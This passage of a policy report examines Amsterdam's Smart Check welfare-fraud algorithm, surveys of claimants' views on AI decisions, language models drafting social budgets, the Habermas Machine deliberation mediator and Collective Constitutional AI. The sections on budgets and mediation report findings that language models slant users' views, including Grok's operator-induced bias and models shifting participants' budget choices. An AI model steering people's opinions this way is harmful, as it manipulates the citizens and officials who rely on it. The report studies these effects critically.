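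The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, about 22 per cent more. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. On these invented numbers, the journalists could correctly report a gap and the city could correctly say that it had not established discrimination. But the city had set out to show that the model did not discriminate, which is harder, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not definitely say this.

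### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. De Koning and others wanted about another year of testing. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. A few months later he said he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot showing that the algorithm "contained enormous bias", a much stronger description than "inconclusive".

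A council committee then received the final evaluation. Openresearch.amsterdam dates this to February 2023, but the pilot had not started by then, so the correct year must be 2024. The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April 2024 the council members agreed with the alderman's decision. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

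The city council had already abolished the Participation Council on 24 January, on a proposal from the city's executive dated 12 December. The municipality said an evaluation had found that the system of participation wasn't working properly, and promised to consult organisations representing recipients while it prepared a new one (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision doesn't connect the abolition to Smart Check.

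### Advice on the purpose, used to improve the method

Amsterdam almost reversed the division in which the public sets the ends and experts choose the means. The Participation Council rejected the aim of scoring applicants for suspicion and asked the city not to develop the algorithm, but the developers used its advice to choose better variables. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a crucial role in developing the algorithm, which is accurate as far as the choice of variables goes.

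Dropping the year of birth answered the objection to that variable, but no choice of variables could have answered the objection that screening everyone was out of proportion to the amount of fraud. De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was too much emotion about the benefit system. He may have been right about the emotion, but a group that opposes a project on principle will naturally go on opposing improved versions of it. Such opposition can have no effect in a consultation that can change only the design.

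The city eventually stopped because of the pilot's results. If the false positive shares had been equal, the alderman would have had no obvious reason to stop, even though the council's objection to the data processing would have been just as strong. Officials had made a bias test the condition for continuing, which replaced the question of whether the city should profile applicants with the question of whether it could do so evenly. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, similarly complained that the many protocols obscured questions on which the city had yet to take a political position, such as what kind of profiling is justified.

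In October 2023, the City of Amsterdam told its audit office that it knew algorithms could be biased but opposed a ban (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Amnesty International, however, wants governments to stop using risk profiling now and lawmakers to prohibit it (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026).

De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The Dutch benefits service has done something similar since 2022, using a model to find parents who may later have to repay childcare benefit and offering them a personal adviser. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), more than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, most of whom the service had found through the model. But the national audit office warned in 2025 that colleagues who investigate abuse could also read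 the advisers' notes. A council of recipients would probably have preferred an algorithm meant to offer help, and would have had good reason to ask who else could see the data.

### Biased caseworkers and a late vote

Smart Check's defenders point out that stopping it did not remove bias from the welfare process. The city had tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision to stop "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

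More recent evidence from another agency supports their concern. In October 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, had found that the fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. In the region that includes Amsterdam, they accounted for 44 per cent of the files and 74 per cent of the fines, according to figures quoted in Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft*. They therefore received about 3.6 times as many fines per file as other people. The percentages alone don't show whether people in the two groups had done similar things, but they are a good reason to test human decisions as carefully as Amsterdam tested its model.

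This defence addresses the charge of discrimination better than it addresses the council's other advice. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind prices, constant demands for paperwork, and officials' distrust of recipients. A model less biased than a caseworker would have left all of these problems unchanged. The city says national law limits what it can do about the distrust, because the law obliges municipalities to punish people.

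Officials can also say that elected politicians had the last word, and that 15 advisers should not be able to veto a policy for a whole city. Lafont's objection to letting small groups decide for everyone else applies to the Participation Council as much as to a mini-public. But city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot, and IJmker felt they were "being informed" and not asked to vote. Their vote in April 2024 confirmed a decision the alderman had already made. If the executive had brought them the Participation Council's letter in March 2022, they might still have approved the project, but they could have debated its purpose with the strongest objections in front of them, before the city had paid for most of the work or used the model on any applicant.

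### What other people think recipients want

A city could try to save time by asking the general public, or by having officials imagine how recipients feel. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan tested how well that works in three surveys of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain (*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, 2025).

The first survey covered 987 Americans, a fifth of them on benefits. Participants saw 36 combinations of speed and error, in which an AI decided a claim between one and six weeks faster than a public servant but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more people. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others answered as they thought the other group, either people on benefits or people not on them, would.

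The second survey covered 1,462 people in Britain, almost half of them on Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes. Participants in this survey who had to predict the other group's ratings earned three pence for each answer within five points of that group's average.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients' support for AI compared with non-recipients' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
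| Non-recipients' error when predicting recipients | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Recipients' error when predicting non-recipients | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low |

The British recipients' error was small enough to be due to chance. Non-recipients guessed wrong even when they could earn money for accuracy, and the researchers found no evidence that knowing a recipient, or having claimed another benefit in the past, made them more accurate. In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Recipients cared about half as much about speed as non-recipients did, and non-recipients overestimated how much it mattered to recipients. Officials who promote AI as a way to pay people sooner may also overestimate how much recipients value speed.

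The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) presents Smart Check as an example of the problem, though it wrongly dates the suspension to 2025. It also describes the results as measuring recipients' trust in AI and says that a right of appeal raised trust slightly. People rated whether they wanted an AI or a public servant to decide, and in Britain the promise of an appeal to a human made no significant difference to that preference. Smart Check was also a different kind of system, since it selected people for investigation and did not reject anyone.

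The gaps are small on a 100-point scale, but averaging can still hide them. A fifth of the sample receives benefits, so with a gap of 5.9 points, the overall average is only about 1.2 points below the non-recipients' view but 4.7 points above the recipients'. A mini-public that matched the population would also consist mostly of non-recipients, who could not reliably correct for this by imagining themselves on welfare. Expert panels may include even fewer recipients. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, which advises the city on algorithms, consists of academic experts.

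The surveys also give some reason to doubt that the Participation Council represents every recipient. Van der Vliet recalled that everyone on the council opposed Smart Check, but the recipients surveyed were only somewhat more opposed to AI than other people. Advocates who have fought the welfare office for decades may distrust it more than recent applicants do. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024. The city could choose a panel of recipients by lot and ask them, before building anything, whether they want it to score applications at all.

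## Language models that allocate budgets and language models that mediate debate

Amsterdam's officials at least knew they were choosing a goal for their model. An official who asks a chatbot to divide a budget without stating a goal may not notice that the chatbot is applying priorities from its training. Researchers have also used language models to help citizens put their own aims into words. Research on both uses is at an early stage, and most of it has little to do with taxes or benefits.

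### Social budgets with no stated goal

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. They told each model that it was a public policy expert, gave it the size of the budget ($390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany) and described the country's main social problems. The model had to split the money among 72 spending lines in 12 areas and briefly justify each amount. The instructions they describe don't include a goal, such as narrowing income gaps. They repeated the request six times for each model and country, producing 48 budgets.

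| Area | Actual share of social spending | Average of the four models | If every line got the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| Health | 25–30% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
| Family and children | 8–10% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

The actual shares are approximate European figures, and the model averages for pensions and housing are for Spain. The model averages for Germany were slightly lower, at 14.1 per cent for pensions and 8.2 per cent for housing.

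Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models mirror public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. That may be right, but the design of the test could explain much of the pattern. The Spanish instructions named the housing crisis and youth unemployment among the country's problems, and the list of spending lines had seven for housing but only five for pensions. As the last column shows, giving every line the same amount would put even more money into housing than the models did.

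The comparison also exaggerates some of the gaps, because the models gave some of their money to education, justice and the environment, which the actual shares leave out. If one counts only the five areas in the table, the models give health and family about their actual shares, but still give pensions only about half of theirs.

Actual spending isn't a standard of fairness either. Much of it pays pensions that people earned long ago through contributions. Someone who thinks the state neglects housing might like the models' budgets, but a government that adopted them would have to cut pensions by more than half, and nobody had told the models that such a cut was acceptable.

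The choice of model made a large difference. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 per cent, a gap of about $69 billion. The models' countries of origin didn't explain the differences, since the most similar budgets came from Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Both concentrated the money in a few areas, while GPT-4o spread it more evenly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed almost the same division for Spain and Germany. Only Claude's budgets changed much, with pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany.

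Some answers varied much more than others when the same request was repeated. Claude allocated 24 to 26 per cent to Spanish pensions in all six runs, but its share for German pensions ranged from 15 to 26 per cent. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 per cent, a difference of about $66 billion. An official could keep asking until the model gave a convenient answer. A stable answer avoids that problem but is no better justified.

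These ranges are more informative than the study's significance tests. With six runs per model, the statistic used to compare two models can't exceed 36, but some reported values are above 500. The researchers apparently counted the lines within each area as separate observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The four models were also well behind the best available by late 2026, so the exact percentages are out of date.

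### How a default reaches a real budget

Suppose a city's finance officer asks a general-purpose chatbot to draft next year's social budget. The officer corrects some obvious mistakes, a manager adjusts a few lines, and the council receives a table with a reason beside each amount. The council may debate the amounts without knowing that the balance between housing and care for older people came from a chatbot.

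People seem to adopt such defaults. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments by Fisher and colleagues (2024), in which participants divided a budget among four government sectors before and after talking to a language model. Some of the models had a liberal or conservative slant, and participants' budgets moved towards that slant even when it conflicted with their own politics. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

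A language model can favor a particular level of pension spending for Spain without anyone at an AI company having chosen it. A model's priorities come partly from the text it learned from and partly from fine-tuning, the later training in which the company rewards some kinds of answer over others. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán attribute the budget pattern to the text because four differently trained models shared it, but they didn't test this. They also cite Rozado (2024), who gave political questionnaires to 24 models and found that the fine-tuned ones leaned left, while models without that training gave no consistent answers.

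The company that offers the assistant can also add a slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to explain users' posts. It reports that Grok's explanations of posts about abortion favoured the pro-life side, and traces this to one part of the instructions X had given the model. A company that sells budgeting software to councils could slant the software's advice in the same way, on purpose or by accident.

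Testing a model's opinions beforehand is only a partial safeguard. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, ranked expanding the US Child Tax Credit above every other policy on a list. But the paper reports a gap between preferences measured this way and what models do, so the ranking may not predict the budget the model would write.

As a simpler precaution, officials can state the goal and the current budget in their request, and tell the council which model they used. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest adding real spending data but haven't tested whether it helps. Residents can also set rules for how officials use language models. In Snohomish County in the United States, news reports about local officials using ChatGPT led to an assembly of randomly selected residents, who wrote guidelines for AI in local government. According to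 Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the county council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the proposals.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that starts from what citizens think. They called it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, known for his work on public deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. A group usually had five members, who never spoke to one another. They spent about 15 minutes on each question:

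1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the program treats these predictions as votes in an election.
4. The program repeats the drafting and the election to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the most popular one becomes the group's first statement.
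5. Everyone privately criticises that statement, and the program uses the criticisms to produce revised versions in the same way.
6. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the first statement.

To compare the program with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the program's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, but the program took only seconds to write a statement rather than several minutes.

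Participants' views also moved closer together. In one of the three main samples, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, and the other samples showed similar changes. Views did not converge in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The procedure may explain this convergence more than the AI does, because views converged similarly when a group preferred the human mediator's statement.

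The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who together resembled the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and heard no experts. Three of its nine questions related to welfare policy: the minimum wage, childcare and the retirement age. Support for raising the minimum wage grew from 77 to 85 per cent. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth grew from 33 to 41 per cent, though this change could be due to chance. The researchers report no clear shift on the retirement age. Neither change shows how high people think the wage should be or how much childcare they want the state to pay for.

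### Agreement that leaves the number open

The election inside the program can favour a statement that avoids the main dispute. It uses the Schulze method, under which a statement wins if it would beat every rival in a head-to-head vote. Suppose five people are discussing policies B and C from the start of the report, and the program has only three draft statements. Two people would rank "The poorest should get more, even if most people earn less" first, and two would choose "Average income matters most". The fifth would choose "Taxes should protect the poorest and reward work", which the other four would rank second. This last statement wins because it beats each rival by three votes to two. Supporters of both policies can endorse it, so a tax optimiser could not use it to choose between B and C.

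In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) warns that AI summaries of public consultations have the same problem and tend to "sand down disagreements". In his invented example, people disagree about whether to put rural clinics or urban hospitals first, but the summary reports broad agreement on expanding health care. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine's design overvalues agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not make consensus the aim of deliberation.

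The developers reply that common ground doesn't have to mean a shared opinion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest that a group could endorse a statement of what it agrees on and where it still disagrees. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also notes that designers could instruct the program to highlight disagreement. Such a statement would be much more useful for setting an objective function. A legislature that received the statement "We want a guaranteed minimum income but disagree on whether it should be 15,000 or 18,000" would know exactly what it has to vote on. But the program learned to write statements that people endorse, and it is unclear whether they would endorse a frank list of disagreements as often as a smoother text.

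The developers also have evidence that minorities kept some influence. They estimated the weight of each side's opinions in the group statement using software that places texts on a scale between two opposing positions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average and had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements. Their weight rose to 36 per cent after the criticisms. But a statement may acknowledge a minority's concern without affecting policies such as the tax rate.

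In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that a program seeking everyone's endorsement might write short, bland statements for a large population. They propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more rounds. This has the advantage that people could check the statement at every level. But a view held by one person at each table would have 100 supporters and could still disappear in the first round if every table treated it as an exception.

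The program also has a scoring rule. An earlier version tried several ways of combining people's predicted approval of a statement. One gave everyone equal weight, as a utilitarian would, and another considered only the person who liked the statement least, as in Rawls's priority for the worst off. The developers later switched to rankings, partly because people could gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they felt. Before a government could use such a mediator to settle what equality requires, it would have to decide how the mediator should treat people who disagree.

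### Whether the mediator steers people

A mediator that writes every draft could push people towards its own slant. Tessler and colleagues tested this in the online assembly by checking whether groups moved towards a position more often when the program's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but a test with 200 people and nine questions could have missed a small effect. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* found that other language models, from several families, added systematic slants when they drafted or improved texts on disputed subjects, and its simulations show how such slants could spread through a social network.

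The test also can't detect steering through the choice of question. Palomo Hernández points out that a language model wrote the candidate questions. It produced 10,000 from 175 examples, and the researchers removed those that might provoke offensive comments or harmful discussion. A group asked whether to raise the minimum wage will probably not discuss whether to top up low pay through the tax system instead. Human organisers have the same power over a citizens' assembly, but its members can at least complain to one another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the Habermas Machine "a very controlled form of deliberation" because its participants have no direct contact.

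Errors in the predicted votes could also favour some people over others. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write standard English. These people might have the most at stake in a discussion of benefits. The developers suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. They also admit that the program assumes people are sincere, and that some might learn to manipulate the result with repeated use.

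Newer projects use AI at other stages of a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a chatbot meant to improve group discussion by helping people reflect on their views. It is instructed not to argue for or against the policy, praise anyone's position or try to make people less extreme. This leaves the group to write its own conclusions, which reduces the room for steering.

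*Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because citizens have limited time to read and reply. A representative will sometimes face a trade-off its citizen never mentioned. It would then have to guess the citizen's preference, and that guess could come from the same defaults that shaped the budgets for Spain and Germany.

Governments have begun to use AI to analyse public comments. Weinberg's examples include a Californian consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires and a land-use dispute in Fort Collins, Colorado, where more than 4,000 residents sent in long answers. None of his examples concerns taxes or welfare. He wants organisers to show participants how the software classified their comments and let them report mistakes. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* similarly argues that people should be able to trace a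 summary back to what participants said. This would matter especially for a budget, where one misread comment can hide a household's reason for opposing a cut.

### From public votes to written principles

The Habermas Machine produces a statement for people to read, whereas Collective Constitutional AI produces instructions for a model. It builds on a method that the AI company Anthropic uses to train Claude. The model judges possible answers against a written list of principles, and training then favours the answers that fit the list better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public could supply the list.

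The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and demands that this kind of training could not meet, leaving 275 statements.

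Software then divided the voters into two groups with different voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

A statement that 90 per cent of each group supports scores 0.81. One that 95 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B support scores 0.48. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. They chose this cut-off because it left 95 statements, the number of separate ideas they had counted in Anthropic's own list. They matched the number mainly because they thought a list of similar length would be less likely to cause problems in training.

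*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but this score is stricter than a simple majority because neither group can impose a principle that the other rejects. Applied to taxation, the same protection would remove the questions that anyone writing an objective function has to answer. "Nobody should go hungry" might win 95 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the other, for a score of 0.86. "The top tax rate should rise" might win 85 and 30 per cent, for a score of 0.26, and would not make the list.

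Huang and colleagues reworded the chosen statements as instructions and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's list. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. This suggests that public input can change a model without making it less capable. However, the researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model follows the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

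The researchers also included each principle separately, "leaving the question of trade-offs up to the model", and say that real use would need much more human input on those trade-offs. Leaving them to the model may be tolerable for a chatbot that has to be both friendly and honest, but less so for a tax system, where trade-offs are most of what people disagree about.

### Words or numbers

Suppose a government gives a language model the written principle "Do the most for the worst off without greatly reducing what others earn". A citizen can understand this sentence, quote it in a complaint or campaign to change it, whereas very few people could do the same with an inequality aversion parameter of 1.3. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes a similar argument for written principles over training on the choices of hired raters, which the public can't easily inspect.

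But like the invented statute at the start of the report, the sentence doesn't settle the choice between policies B and C. The model would pick one and could give a plausible reason for either. With an inequality aversion of 1.3, the calculation gives C every time, and anyone with the data can check it. The budget experiments suggest how much consistency a government might lose by relying on words, since DeepSeek gave health care 7 per cent in one run and 24 per cent in another under the same instructions.

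Stating goals in words is safer in other ways. A formula can contain a mistake that no reader of a sentence would make. For example, the tax score from Karten and colleagues can rise when everyone becomes poorer. Words can also cover things that are hard to measure, such as whether inspectors treat claimants with respect. More specific wording also helps. Kundu and co-authors, cited in *C3AI*, found that a few general principles made a model relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour.

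A government could use written principles and people's choices in particular cases to check each other. Huang and colleagues suggest asking people to judge how a model behaves in particular cases. When citizens compare policies so that economists can derive a formula from their choices, they could also write down the principle behind those choices. If the formula later led to a policy that seems to violate the principle, officials would have reason to look for a mistake, and citizens could cite the written principle.

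The United States rewrote its formula for allocating donated kidneys after public debate, without help from a language model. Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 paper with this example. The old formula used patients' waiting time and the years of life a transplant would add, and critics thought it unfair to some groups. Patients, doctors and others commented over many rounds in a process that took 20 years, and the new formula weighs ten variables. An AI mediator might shorten the rounds of comment, but people would still have to decide how much a year on the waiting list should count relative to an added year of life.
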